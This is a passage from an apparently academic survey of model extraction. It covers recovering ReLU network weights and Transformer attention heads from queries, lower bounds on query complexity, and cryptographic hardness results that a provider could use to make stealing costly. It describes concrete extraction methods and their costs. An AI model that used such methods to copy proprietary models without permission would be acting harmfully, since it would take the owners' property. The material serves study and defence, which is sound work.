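Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute that judgement for deep networks in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The attack finds a neuron only if the neuron is active on some of the tested inputs and inactive on others. Ito et al. call a neuron *persistent* if it is almost always active and *dead* if it is almost never active.

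They trained networks with 20 layers of up to 256 neurons on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, five for each data set, and measured how often each neuron was active on random inputs. For the neuron least likely to switch in each layer, the probability of being in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. When they ran the search for bends, the number found for each neuron was roughly proportional to how often that neuron switched. If a neuron is inactive on one input in a billion, the attacker can expect to search on the order of a billion times before finding the bends it needs.

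A copy can leave out dead neurons without harm. A persistent neuron still contributes to the next layer, so leaving it out distorts the weights that the attacker recovers there. In the experiments, collecting more bends reduced this distortion only up to a point. The distortion was smaller in wider networks, but the attacker can't choose the target's width.

The two papers' experiments are compatible, since one network had four hidden layers and the others had about 20. The papers disagree about how the work an attack requires grows with depth. Ito and colleagues measured exponential growth in particular trained networks, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution, but did not prove that it occurs for every attack. An attacker might find inputs that switch these neurons more often. But the polynomial-time claim assumes that an attacker can find bends for every neuron, and Ito and colleagues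 give strong evidence against that assumption.

They also propose a remedy called *cross-layer extraction*. While a persistent neuron stays active, its ReLU has no effect, so it passes a weighted sum of its inputs to the next layer. The attacker can therefore treat neurons in the next layer as if they received these inputs directly, and recover the persistent neuron's contribution from the next layer's bends. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the method recovers only combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the outputs. In tests on layers with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons, the recovered combinations matched the true ones almost perfectly.

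The copy may not be exact, because it can be wrong whenever a neuron that the attacker took to be persistent or dead switches state. If there are 100 such neurons and each is in its rarer state on at most one input in a billion, the copy is correct on at least all but one input in ten million. This PAC-style guarantee applies to inputs drawn from the distribution on which the attacker observed the neurons.

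Ito and colleagues describe both their own attack and the original as entirely theoretical, because both assume that the attacker can locate bends without numerical error. Rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and whether the attacks would still work in practice is an open problem. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) addresses a different obstacle, the time needed to group bends. It speeds up the grouping by several orders of magnitude, though this doesn't make persistent neurons switch more often, and it extends the attack to a small convolutional network.

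### Recovering attention heads

Most language models are Transformers, which combine ReLU-like layers with *attention*. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how to recover the parameters of an attention layer from value queries, whereas the results on low-rank language models produce a copy of the output distribution.

The input is a sequence of tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and q is the last token. An attention head has a d × d matrix W and a vector v. It gives each token x a weight proportional to exp(xᵀWq) and outputs the weighted average of xᵀv over all tokens. The layer has H heads and returns the sum of their outputs, a single number. The attacker can submit any sequence of real-valued vectors but sees only this sum.

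To separate the heads, the attacker submits a slightly different token, q + u, followed by m copies of q, and subtracts the output for q alone. The result is

R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + … + c_H r_H/(m + r_H),

where r = exp(uᵀWq) and c = uᵀv for each head. With one head, two values of m are enough. If R(1) = 2 and R(2) = 1.5, then 2(1 + r) = 1.5(2 + r), so r = 2 and c = 3. With H heads, 2H values determine every r and c.

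The attacker must then work out which values from different queries belong to the same head. It can do this because uᵀWq, the logarithm of r, is additive in u. Suppose two heads give 1 and 4 for one vector u, and 2 and 7 for another. If the sum of the two vectors gives 3 and 11, then 1 belongs with 2, and 4 with 7. Once the attacker has matched enough values, it can solve linear equations for every W and v.

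The attack takes exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 value queries, all of which the attacker can choose in advance. For eight heads and d = 64, that is 131,057 queries to recover 33,280 parameters, or $13 at Amazon's old price. An attacker who knows only an upper limit on the number of heads can use that limit as H. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues had recovered a single head earlier in 2026. Their method for several heads required each head to occupy a separate part of the vector space, and the attacker had to know these parts beforehand.

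Kim and Kim prove that the attack succeeds with probability one over its random choice of vectors, if all outputs and calculations are exact. It recovers the heads in no particular order. Heads with the same W assign the same weights, so the attack can find only the sum of their v vectors, and it misses them if that sum is 0. It also can't recover the separate matrices from which a Transformer builds W, since only their product affects the output.

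Requiring exact outputs is a severe restriction. With outputs of 180 digits, the attack recovered every head in every test. With outputs rounded to double precision, it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs for two heads with d = 3, but in only one of 100 for four heads and in none for eight. The attacker's own calculations stayed at high precision, so rounding the outputs was enough to cause these failures.

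The method also extends to a Transformer with one attention layer followed by a single ReLU layer without biases. The attacker submits a sequence X and its negative −X, then subtracts the two outputs. This cancels the effect of the ReLUs and gives the attention layer's answer to an ordinary value query. Under further conditions, the attacker can then build an equivalent Transformer with finitely many queries, but the theorem gives no polynomial bound on their number. A public language model also accepts only words from a fixed vocabulary, so an outsider can't submit −X or most of the other vectors the attack needs.

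## The fewest queries any attacker can need

The algorithms so far show how many queries are enough. A provider would rather know the minimum that every attacker needs, whatever algorithm it uses and however much it computes. This minimum depends on properties of the concept class that learning theorists call *dimensions*. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight of them.

Two classes, each with N inputs and N concepts, show how much these dimensions can differ. In the class of *thresholds*, an applicant has one of N income levels, and the lender approves everyone at or above a secret level. In the class of *singletons*, the lender approves exactly one of N profiles.

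### Counting the candidates

A membership query has two possible answers, so a learner that makes at most q of them can output at most 2^q different copies. It must output a different copy for each of the |C| concepts in the class C, because one copy can't match two different targets. It therefore needs at least log₂|C| queries, a lower bound called the *counting bound*.

Binary search matches the bound for thresholds, using log₂ N queries, rounded up. The earlier search for an income cutoff in whole cents up to $1 million took 27 queries, and no method can guarantee success with 26. For singletons the counting bound is the same, but the learner needs N − 1 queries. With N = 2⁴⁰, the learner needs about 1.1 trillion queries, although the bound is 40.

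If each answer contains b bits, the learner needs at least log₂|C|/b queries, so richer answers lower the bound. A single equivalence query can reveal the secret profile because the counterexample can be any of N inputs.

### Labels that single out one concept

Suppose a helpful teacher knows the target f and chooses which labels to reveal. A *teaching set* for f is a set of inputs whose labels fit no other concept in the class. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the largest number of labels the teacher needs for any concept in the class.

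In *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*, Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues credit Goldman and Kearns with showing that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of membership queries. A learner that never errs can stop only when the target is the only concept in the class that fits the answers, so the inputs it queried form a teaching set. The teacher is the benchmark for the learner, as the rival is in the competitive ratio.

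The teaching dimension of thresholds is 2, because the labels of the cutoff level and the level below it identify the threshold. For singletons it is 1, because the teacher reveals the approved profile. The teaching dimension does not measure how hard it is for the learner to find that profile.

A learner that may occasionally err can sometimes succeed with fewer queries than the teaching dimension. Arunachalam, Gilani and Mande (2026), in *Optimal Quantum-Classical Separations for Exact Learning*, construct a class whose inputs fall into q² blocks. The target either rejects every input or has one active block, in which q² secret bits determine the labels. Proving that a block is inactive takes q² queries, so a deterministic learner needs at least q⁴ queries to rule out every block. A learner that may err can make a few random queries in each block instead. These will probably find the active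 block, if there is one, because the target accepts at least a quarter of the inputs in it. Another q² queries then reveal the secret bits.

For q = 10, a deterministic learner needs at least 10,000 queries, while a randomised learner has a 99% chance of success with 1,800. Randomness does not help this much with singletons, as the search for the secret profile showed.

### Labelings outside the class

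With singletons, the adversary answers as if the lender rejected everyone. This labeling isn't in the class, so the teaching dimension doesn't cover it. *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) covers such labelings with the *extended teaching dimension*, here called E. Each labeling h of the inputs, inside or outside the class, has a smallest set of inputs on which at most one concept in the class agrees with h. E is the size of the largest of these sets over all h.

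Every exact learner needs at least E membership queries, where E is the number needed to narrow the class to at most one concept when the answers come from the worst-case function h. Suppose an adversary answers each query x with h(x). After fewer than E queries, at least two concepts still fit the answers, so the learner can't tell which is the target.

For thresholds, E is 2. If h rejects the highest income level, that label alone rules out every threshold. If h rejects only lower levels, its labels for the highest level it rejects and the level just above leave only one possible cutoff. If h rejects nobody, its approval of the lowest level is enough. For singletons, the labeling "reject everyone" gives E = N − 1, because any N − 2 rejections still leave two candidates.

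The extended teaching dimension also gives an upper bound, which uses the majority vote:

1. Let h be the majority vote of the concepts that fit all the answers so far.
2. Find a set of at most E inputs on which at most one concept agrees with h, and query them all.
3. If every answer matches h, at most one concept is left, so stop. If some answer differs from h, at least half of the remaining concepts are gone, so return to step 1.

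The list can halve at most log₂|C| times before one concept remains, so E log₂|C| queries are enough. For thresholds, the bound is 2 log₂ N, about twice the number of queries binary search uses.

Hegedüs's sharper form comes from choosing the order of the queries in step 2. The learner always takes the input on which the most concepts that have agreed with h so far now disagree with it. Suppose the first answer that contradicts h comes at the i-th query. The surviving concepts are those that first disagree with h at that point. The groups that first disagreed at each earlier query were at least as large, and no concept belongs to two groups, so at most one concept in i survives. An expensive round therefore eliminates more candidates. The total is at most

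E + (E/log₂ E) log₂|C|.

For a class with 2¹⁰⁰ concepts and E = 64, this reduces the upper bound from 6,400 queries to 1,131. Counting gives a lower bound of 100. Bshouty and Makhoul (2018), in *On Polynomial time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree*, credit Moshkov with the same bounds and with examples where the sharper upper bound is optimal up to a constant factor, so no upper bound that depends only on E and |C| can be much lower.

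Bshouty and Makhoul also analyse a simpler learner, which always makes the query that splits the remaining concepts most evenly. They define the *density* Q of a class using a group of concepts in which every query has an answer that eliminates at most about a fraction 1/Q of the group. Every learner needs at least Q queries, and the even-splitting learner needs at most Q ln|C|. The adversary arguments in the earlier sections give lower bounds of this kind, and E is at most one below the best such bound.

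The halving argument needs a finite class. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, tried to extend it to infinite classes in a setting where the learner may query any input but only has to label a finite sample correctly. They found a class in which two well-chosen labels always determine the rest of the sample's labels, yet the number of queries needed for error ε still grows as a power of 1/ε. Halving the class would require counting its concepts, and infinitely many can share the same labels on the sample.

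### Certificates for both kinds of query

If the majority vote is a permitted hypothesis, the learner can submit it as an equivalence query. Otherwise, the learner needs another way to use it. A *certificate* for a labeling h is a set of inputs such that no concept in the class agrees with h on all of them, which proves that h is not the target. Let d be the maximum size of the smallest certificate, over all labelings that the learner may not submit.

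The learner again computes the majority vote h. If it may submit h, any counterexample eliminates at least half of the candidates. If not, it makes membership queries on a certificate of at most d inputs. The target can't agree with h on all of them, so at least one answer contradicts the majority and eliminates at least half of the candidates. So d log₂|C| queries are enough, provided d is at least 1.

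Conversely, every learner needs at least d − 1 queries. The adversary chooses a forbidden labeling h whose smallest certificate has d inputs. It answers membership queries according to h and answers each submitted hypothesis with an input on which that hypothesis differs from h. After fewer than d − 1 answers, at least two concepts are left. If only one were left, adding an input on which it differs from h would give a certificate with fewer than d inputs, which is impossible.

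For proper learning of singletons, the certificate for "reject everyone" must contain all N inputs, because any profile left out could be the approved one. So d = N, and the learner needs at least N − 1 queries. If "reject everyone" is a permitted hypothesis, every other labeling that is not a singleton approves at least two profiles. Any two of them form a certificate, so d falls to 2. This is why one extra hypothesis had such a large effect on the search for the secret profile.

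Monotone DNF formulas with at most m terms over n features also have short certificates. If a labeling is not monotone, two profiles are enough to prove it. If it is monotone but needs more than m terms, the certificate consists of m + 1 minimal approved profiles and, for each, the rejected profiles with one fewer feature. Any formula that agrees with all these labels needs a separate term for each minimal profile. The certificate therefore has at most (m + 1)(n + 1) profiles, or 410,041 for 40 terms and 10,000 features.

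Hellerstein, Pillaipakkamnatt, Raghavan and Wilkins turned this idea into a complete criterion in *How many queries are needed to learn?* (1996), and Hegedüs found it independently. A learner can identify a class with polynomially many membership and equivalence queries, using hypotheses of polynomial size, exactly when the class has certificates of polynomial size. For every function too complex for the learner to submit as a hypothesis, a certificate must prove that no concept of size s matches that function. The criterion does not limit computation, so the learner may need exponential time to find the majority vote or the certificate.

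Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro's *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries* defines a single measure that equals E for membership queries and differs from d by at most one when both kinds of query are allowed. The paper also replaces log₂|C| with ln|C| in the upper bound, which lowers the bound by about 30%.

Hayashi and colleagues give a test that also applies to other kinds of query. If the learner knows the target's size, polynomially many queries are enough exactly when every group of two or more candidates has a *good query*, which is a query of polynomial size that eliminates at least a polynomially small share of the group, such as one in n², whatever the answer. A provider planning a new kind of explanation could apply this test to it.

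### Counting wrong guesses

If the learner makes only equivalence queries and may submit any hypothesis, the number of wrong guesses it must make in the worst case equals the *Littlestone dimension* L of the concept class. L is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree in which each branching point has an input, its two branches stand for "approve" and "reject", and the labels along every path fit some concept in the class. Maass and Turan (1992) present Littlestone's proof of this equality in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models*.

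The adversary starts at the top of the tree and returns the input there as a counterexample to the first guess. It then follows the branch that contradicts the guess and repeats this at the next input. It can do this L times before it reaches a leaf.

The learner can also avoid making more than L wrong guesses. For each input x, it divides the remaining concepts into those that label x positive and those that label it negative, and predicts the label given by the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have dimension L, or joining their trees under x would make a tree of depth L + 1. Each counterexample therefore leaves a group with a smaller dimension.

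For thresholds, binary search follows this tree, so L is log₂ N rounded down. For singletons, L is 1 because one approval identifies the singleton. If the income cutoff can be any real number, the tree can go on forever and L is infinite, which is why no finite number of wrong guesses was enough.

The Littlestone dimension is at most log₂|C|, because a complete tree of depth L needs 2^L different concepts. It can be much smaller. Maass and Turan describe a class for which two wrong guesses are enough, but the number of wrong guesses the majority vote makes grows with the logarithm of the class size. If the hypothesis based on Littlestone dimensions replaces the majority vote in the certificate argument, the upper bound for both kinds of query becomes dL, which can be finite even for an infinite class.

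These bounds assume the least helpful counterexamples. A thief who finds counterexamples among random applicants may do better. If a proper learner of singletons guesses the wrong profile and receives either that profile or the approved one as a counterexample, with equal probability, it makes two wrong guesses on average instead of up to N − 1. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) proves more generally that, in a randomised model of equivalence queries, the expected number of queries grows at most linearly with the Littlestone dimension.

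### A lower bound for both kinds of query

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its concepts can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Decision trees with s leaves have a VC dimension of at least s, because we can pick one input from each leaf and label the leaves freely. The VC dimension determines roughly how many random examples a PAC learner needs. It is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, so it is also a lower bound on the number of queries for learners that use only equivalence queries or only membership queries.

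A learner that uses both membership and equivalence queries can do slightly better. Maass and Turan give an example with VC dimension n. It has n ordinary inputs and one special input, whose label shows whether the target approves more than half of the others. The learner queries the special input, starts from "approve everything" or "reject everything" accordingly, and corrects its guess one counterexample at a time. It needs at most n/2 + 1 queries. A more elaborate version reduces the number to about 0.41n.

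Maass and Turan prove that a learner needs at least v/7 queries, where v is the VC dimension, even if it can use both membership and equivalence queries and submit any hypothesis. In their proof, an adversary chooses answers that rule out as few labelings of a shattered set as possible. Its answer to a membership query rules out at most half of the remaining labelings. An equivalence query can rule out more, but while more than 2^(v/3) labelings remain, some counterexample leaves at least 6% of them. For trees with 100 leaves, this lower bound is only 15 queries.

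*Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries* (Auer and Long, 1999) settled a question that Maass and Turan had left open. Auer and Long showed that if the learner may submit any hypothesis, adding membership queries saves at most a constant factor over the Littlestone dimension. They note that earlier results make this constant the best possible, so it is presumably the 0.41 of the example above. The saving for monotone DNF formulas, from 25 billion queries to about 400,000, was therefore possible only because the learner's hypotheses had to be short DNF formulas.

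The table compares the two classes for N of at least 3. Equivalence queries are counted by wrong guesses, without the final "yes".

| Measure | Thresholds | Singletons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting bound | log₂ N | log₂ N |
| Teaching dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Extended teaching dimension | 2 | N − 1 |
| VC dimension | 1 | 1 |
| Littlestone dimension | log₂ N, rounded down | 1 |
| Membership queries alone | log₂ N, rounded up | N − 1 |
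| Equivalence queries alone, any hypothesis | log₂ N, rounded down | 1 |
| Equivalence queries alone, proper | log₂ N, rounded down | N − 1 |
| Both kinds, proper | log₂ N, rounded down | N − 1 |

### What a provider can conclude

The counting bound is always too low to show that stealing a model is expensive. If every model in a class can be described in at most b bits, the class has at most about 2^b members, so the bound is at most about b labels. For trees with 100 leaves and 40 features, that limit is 825 labels, which would cost about 8 cents at Amazon's old price. For the network with 935,370 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, the limit is about 30 million labels, which would cost about $3,000.

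The lower bound for membership queries can be much higher only if some group of concepts is hard to tell apart, and such concepts give nearly the same answers. By Bshouty and Makhoul's bound, if exact learning takes 1,000 ln|C| queries, the density is at least 1,000. This means that in some group of concepts, fewer than one in 1,000 disagree with the majority vote on any given input. The majority vote therefore differs from an average member of the group on less than 0.1% of applicants, whatever their distribution.

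If we ignore computation, approximate copies are cheap for the same class of trees. Labels for about 57,500 random applicants cost $5.75, and by the general sampling bound, any 100-leaf tree that fits those labels is wrong on at most 1% of applicants, with 95% confidence.

The lower bounds also depend on what the attacker knows. Suppose the attacker knows only that the lender's rule is a tree with at most 100 leaves. Changing a tree's label for any one profile takes at most 40 extra leaves, so for every profile, some tree in this class differs from the lender's four-leaf rule only on that profile. To prove that a copy is exact, the attacker must therefore query the full table, which costs $110 million.

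An attacker who knows that the tree has at most four leaves has at most 5.12 million candidates to consider. Any two that compute different functions disagree on at least 1/64 of all profiles. A list of 2,000 random profiles has a better than 70% chance of distinguishing all the different functions, so some fixed list of that length must do so. Publishing the tree's size would therefore reduce what the broker must pay to identify the function with certainty from $110 million to 20 cents, the price of labels for that list.

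Lower bounds on the number of queries apply only to methods that must work for every concept in the class. They don't apply to a single model, because an attacker who happens to guess that model needs no queries. A lender can therefore say that any method that works for the whole class will need a trillion queries for some models in it, but can't say that stealing its own model will take that many.

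Restricting the inputs an attacker can submit can raise the number of queries needed even for an approximate copy. Wang and Dughmi compare attackers who can submit any input with attackers who must choose from a pool of real ones. For linear classifiers with two numeric features, an attacker who can submit any input needs a number of labels proportional to ln(1/ε) to reach error ε, while one limited to the pool needs a number proportional to 1/ε. Reducing the error tenfold therefore adds a fixed number of labels for the first attacker but multiplies the number for the second by about ten. The restriction helps a lender much less if the lender approves only incomes within a secret range. Such a range can be arbitrarily narrow, so even an attacker who can submit any income needs a number of labels that grows faster than ln(1/ε).

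## When queries suffice but computation does not

The bounds in the last section place no limit on the attacker's computation between queries. This greatly favors the attacker when the concept class is rich, because labels that cost a dollar can determine a function that no known method could recover from them in practice.

*Boolean circuits* are one of the most expressive classes. A circuit is a list of gates. Each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of features or earlier gates, and the last gate gives the label. Any program that runs in polynomial time has an equivalent circuit of polynomial size, so the class covers every classifier that a provider can run in practice, including trees and neural networks with rounded weights.

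Suppose the lender's classifier is a circuit of 1,000 gates over 40 features. There are at most 3 × 1,040² ways to choose the type and inputs of each gate, so there are fewer than 2²¹⁶³⁰ circuits. The majority vote therefore needs at most about 21,600 improper equivalence queries. But as with decision trees, there are far too many candidates to evaluate one by one.

### Drawing candidates at random

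In *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning*, Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues (1996) showed that an *NP oracle* would solve this problem. An NP oracle decides whether a solution exists to any problem for which a computer could quickly check a proposed solution. For example, the learner can ask whether any circuit of 1,000 gates fits all the labels it has seen, then find one by asking about the circuit's description one bit at a time.

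A counterexample to that circuit might eliminate it and hardly any other candidates, so the learner needs to submit something close to the candidates' majority vote. Tamon (2014), in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*, explains that the vote of a modest random sample of candidates is close enough. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani had already shown how to draw such a sample with an NP oracle.

For 40 features, 259 random candidates are enough. If at least three quarters of all candidates give a profile the same label, then by Hoeffding's inequality the sample's majority gives it the other label with probability at most e^(−259/8). Summed over all 1.1 trillion profiles, this probability is still below 1%. So when the sample's majority is wrong on a profile, that counterexample almost certainly eliminates at least a quarter of the candidates. The learner needs at most about 53,000 equivalence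 queries on average, allowing for an occasional bad sample. Each hypothesis contains 259 circuits and some gates to count their votes, so it is about 260 times as large as the target.

The same method learns DNF formulas, using hypotheses that are ANDs of ORs of ANDs. Angluin's fingerprint argument rules out using DNF formulas as the hypotheses instead.

Bshouty, Cleve and colleagues also cover the broker's usual situation, in which the lender answers only membership queries. If polynomially many such queries are enough for a learner with unlimited computing power, they are also enough for a randomised learner that runs in expected polynomial time with an NP oracle.

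For monotone rules, the oracle can replace a teacher. The broker keeps one list of feature sets that guarantee approval and another of feature sets whose absence guarantees rejection. The oracle finds a profile that neither list settles. The broker buys its label, then changes features one at a time until it has a new entry for one of the lists. When no unsettled profile remains, the copy is exact.

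The rule (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) has two entries of the first kind and four of the second. A rule with 20 such pairs has 20 of the first kind but 1,048,576 of the second. The earlier lower bound of 1,048,575 queries for rules of this type therefore still applies with the oracle, which saves computation but supplies no information about the target.

### Why hardness needs an assumption

*How many queries are needed to learn?* explains why nobody has proved outright that such a gap between queries and computation exists. Its theorem concerns *honest* classes. *On the Power of Equivalence Queries* (Gavaldà, 1994) defines a class as honest if a computer can quickly check whether a string describes a concept in the class and whether that concept contains a given input. Trees, formulas, automata and circuits all meet this condition.

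By the theorem, if a proper learner can identify an honest class with polynomially many membership and equivalence queries, but no proper learner can do so in polynomial time, then P differs from NP.

The proof gives the learner a stronger oracle, which answers questions with up to four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every". One such question is whether there is a query that eliminates many candidates for every possible answer. With this oracle, the learner can learn the class in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, an ordinary program could replace the oracle, because it could settle the innermost layer quickly, which would turn the next layer into an NP question, and so on outwards. The learner could then learn the class in polynomial time without the oracle. Köbler and Lindner reduced the four layers to two in *Oracles in NP(NP) are sufficient for exact learning*, and proved the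 corresponding result for each kind of query alone.

A proof that an honest class has this gap would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP. Gavaldà contrasts circuits with DNF formulas in this respect. Angluin's lower bound on proper equivalence queries for DNF formulas needs no assumption, because the answers contain too little information, whereas circuits could be learned efficiently from equivalence queries alone if P equalled NP.

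The strongest hardness results require more than the assumption that P ≠ NP. That assumption implies only that some instances of a problem are hard, while a provider that wants to keep a secret needs the instances it picks at random to be hard.

### Pseudorandom functions

Cryptographers start from *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since no known method for ordinary computers recovers the primes efficiently from their product.

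Anyone with the secret key to a *pseudorandom function* can compute it quickly. Someone without the key can request the function's label on any inputs they choose, but still cannot efficiently distinguish it from a function whose labels all came from coin tosses. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. Their construction uses a generator that expands one random-looking string into two of the same length. Starting with the key, it expands the current string once for each bit of the input, keeping the first half if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The label is one bit of the final string.

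No efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function, even if it chooses its own queries. Suppose a learner could predict one with 75% accuracy on new random inputs. We could then use it to tell whether a box contains a pseudorandom function or coin tosses. We let the learner query the box, then compare its predictions with the box's labels on 100 random inputs that it has not queried. About 75 predictions would be right for the pseudorandom function, but only about 50 for the coin tosses, because each label is independent of the others. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. With more test inputs, the same argument rules out 51% accuracy.

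Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1995), credit Valiant with applying this argument to circuits. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict every polynomial-size circuit, even with membership queries. Adding equivalence queries wouldn't help, because a learner could replace them with random samples and still predict well.

Suppose the lender runs each profile through a standard cipher such as AES with a secret 128-bit key and approves the applicant if the first output bit is 1. By the general sampling bound, with 95% confidence, any key that fits the labels of about 9,200 random profiles mislabels at most 1% of profiles. Those labels cost 92 cents at Amazon's old price, but a thief who tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The cheapest known attack is to buy the full table for $110 million.

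The lender's model with a single secret profile was hard to copy exactly but easy to approximate, since "reject everyone" was almost always right. With an AES-based model, if AES is pseudorandom, an efficient thief can't do noticeably better than guessing on profiles it has not queried.

### From eavesdroppers to thieves

Circuits are a very broad class. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that are hard to learn from random examples, treating the learner as an eavesdropper on encrypted messages.

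A small example uses the secret primes 3 and 7 and their published product, 21. To send the bit 0, the sender chooses a number that has no factor in common with 21, squares it and sends the remainder after division by 21. To send the bit 1, the sender subtracts that remainder from 21 and sends the result. If the chosen number is 2, the message is 4 for the bit 0 and 17 for the bit 1. The recipient divides the message by 3 and reads a remainder of 1 as the bit 0 and a remainder of 2 as the bit 1. With larger primes, the recipient checks whether a square number could leave the same remainder, and nobody knows an efficient test that works without the primes.

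An eavesdropper on a public-key system can encrypt its own bits to produce as many labelled examples of decryption as it wants. If it could learn the decryption rule from them, it could read everyone's messages. Kearns and Valiant showed that polynomial-size Boolean formulas and automata without loops can compute simplified versions of such rules, so an efficient learner for either class would break the encryption. This holds even if the learner can output any hypothesis that is quick to evaluate and only has to do slightly better than guessing.

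Angluin's L* algorithm learns automata efficiently, so the ability to choose queries can remove this hardness. In the encrypted setting, a membership query is a request to decrypt a ciphertext the attacker chooses, and ordinary encryption may not be secure against such requests. Naor and Yung designed an encryption scheme that is, and Angluin and Kharitonov used refinements of it to prove that several classes remain unpredictable even with membership queries.

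| Class | The learner receives | Assumption | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuits of polynomial size | random examples and membership queries | one-way functions exist | Valiant |
| Boolean formulas, automata without loops, threshold circuits of constant depth | random examples | one of three number problems is intractable | Kearns and Valiant |
| Boolean formulas, threshold circuits of constant depth, unions or intersections of automata, nondeterministic automata, context-free grammars | random examples and membership queries | the same | Angluin and Kharitonov |

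The three problems are inverting RSA encryption, recognising squares as in the example, and factoring products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Threshold circuits resemble simple neural networks because each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are 1.

A web firewall may block any request that matches one of many patterns, which makes its filter a union of automata. L\* could copy each pattern efficiently if the attacker could query it separately, but a single automaton that combines ten 20-state patterns may need about ten trillion states.

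Angluin and Kharitonov also show that formulas remain hard to learn when each feature occurs at most three times. They replace each occurrence of a feature with a separate copy and add a condition that all copies of the feature agree. Each copy occurs once in the original formula and twice in the condition. A query on an input where the copies disagree always returns "reject", so it reveals nothing. By contrast, a learner with both membership and equivalence queries can learn formulas in which each feature occurs only once.

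Limiting the permitted inputs can have a similar effect. Angluin and Kharitonov note that, under the same cryptographic assumptions, even single automata become hard to learn if the learner may query only strings from a certain restricted set.

### Signatures and DNF formulas

Angluin and Kharitonov prove that, if some one-way function is hard for all polynomial-size circuits to invert, membership queries do not help an efficient learner predict DNF formulas: either an efficient learner can predict them without membership queries, or no efficient learner can predict them even with such queries.

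The proof uses *digital signatures*. Only the owner of a secret key can sign new messages, but anyone can check a signature with the public key. The proof works with CNF formulas, which become DNF formulas when the labels are swapped. Given any CNF formula for profiles x, we can build a larger one whose input also contains a signature for x and a step-by-step record of the signature check. The larger formula accepts an input only if the original formula accepts x, the signature is valid and the record is correct. A CNF formula can express this because each step of the check involves only a few bits.

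Now suppose a learner can predict these larger formulas with membership queries. We can use it to predict the original formulas from random examples alone:

1. Create a pair of keys and sign every random example before passing it to the learner.
2. If the learner queries an input without a valid signature or record, answer "reject".
3. If the input is valid and its profile is among the random examples, answer with the label already seen.

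The only other possibility is a valid signature on a new profile, which would be a forgery. So we can answer all the learner's queries without querying the target.

The theorem doesn't prove that DNF formulas are hard to learn. It also allows distributions that the learner can't sample by itself, and Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help when the learner can sample the distribution. Queries do help under some distributions. In 1997, Jackson gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns DNF formulas with membership queries when profiles are uniformly distributed. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, note that queries often speed up learning in such settings.

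The general problem is still open. The majority vote needs few queries, so the obstacle is computation. Servedio gives the fastest known method for PAC learning formulas with s terms from random examples under any distribution. It runs in time 2^(n^(1/3) log s), up to further logarithmic factors in the exponent, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ but faster than any polynomial. For formulas with k terms, *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* improves on the running time polynomial in n and 2ᵏ that Blum and Rudich achieved in 1992.

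*DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) gives two algorithms that use membership queries and random examples drawn from any distribution. One works for every DNF formula but returns only a list of candidate terms, at least one of which occurs in the target. The other produces an accurate copy of any formula in a broad subclass in quasipolynomial time, such as n^(log n).

### Hard classes and trained models

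These theorems show that no efficient method can steal every model in a class. The result is stronger for pseudorandom functions, because almost every key gives a function that is hard to copy. But a lender normally finds its classifier by training on past applicants, and training is itself an efficient learning method. Training could not have found a decryption rule from labelled examples any more than the eavesdropper could. If training produced a useful classifier, some efficient method can learn the useful pattern from examples, and a thief may be able to use the same method on labels bought from the lender.

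This argument supports stealing for task accuracy more than exact copying. A trained network also depends on its random starting weights and on accidents of its training data, and nothing guarantees that a thief can reproduce their effects efficiently. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) points out that known hardness results for networks with random weights cover only statistical-query learners. These results leave open whether extraction is cryptographically hard, so the paper investigates this experimentally. Researchers later recovered a network with 935,370 parameters from labels alone, though under idealised precision, which suggests that ordinary training does not reliably make extraction hard in this sense.

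These theorems do not cover the case in which the lender's model only roughly resembles the class that the broker assumes, such as small decision trees, though a thief may face it. In *agnostic learning*, the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in its class, whatever the target is. *On the Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning* proves that if the learner must succeed under every distribution, any class that can be learned agnostically with membership queries can also be learned agnostically without them. Membership queries can help, however, when the learner only has to succeed under a particular distribution.

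More labels sometimes reduce the computation needed to learn a model. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a class, constructed by Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, that a learner with unlimited time can learn from few examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient learner needs many more examples, but it can learn the class once it has them. So even if a lender's model is hard to learn from 1,000 labels, the lender can't conclude that a thief with a million labels will fail.

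### Building the hardness in

*SoK* (2021), a survey of machine-learning governance, reports an argument that any reasonably accurate model leaks information that enables extraction. Such a model does leak information, but the AES example shows that a thief may be unable to use it. A provider could therefore try to add a pseudorandom function to its model.

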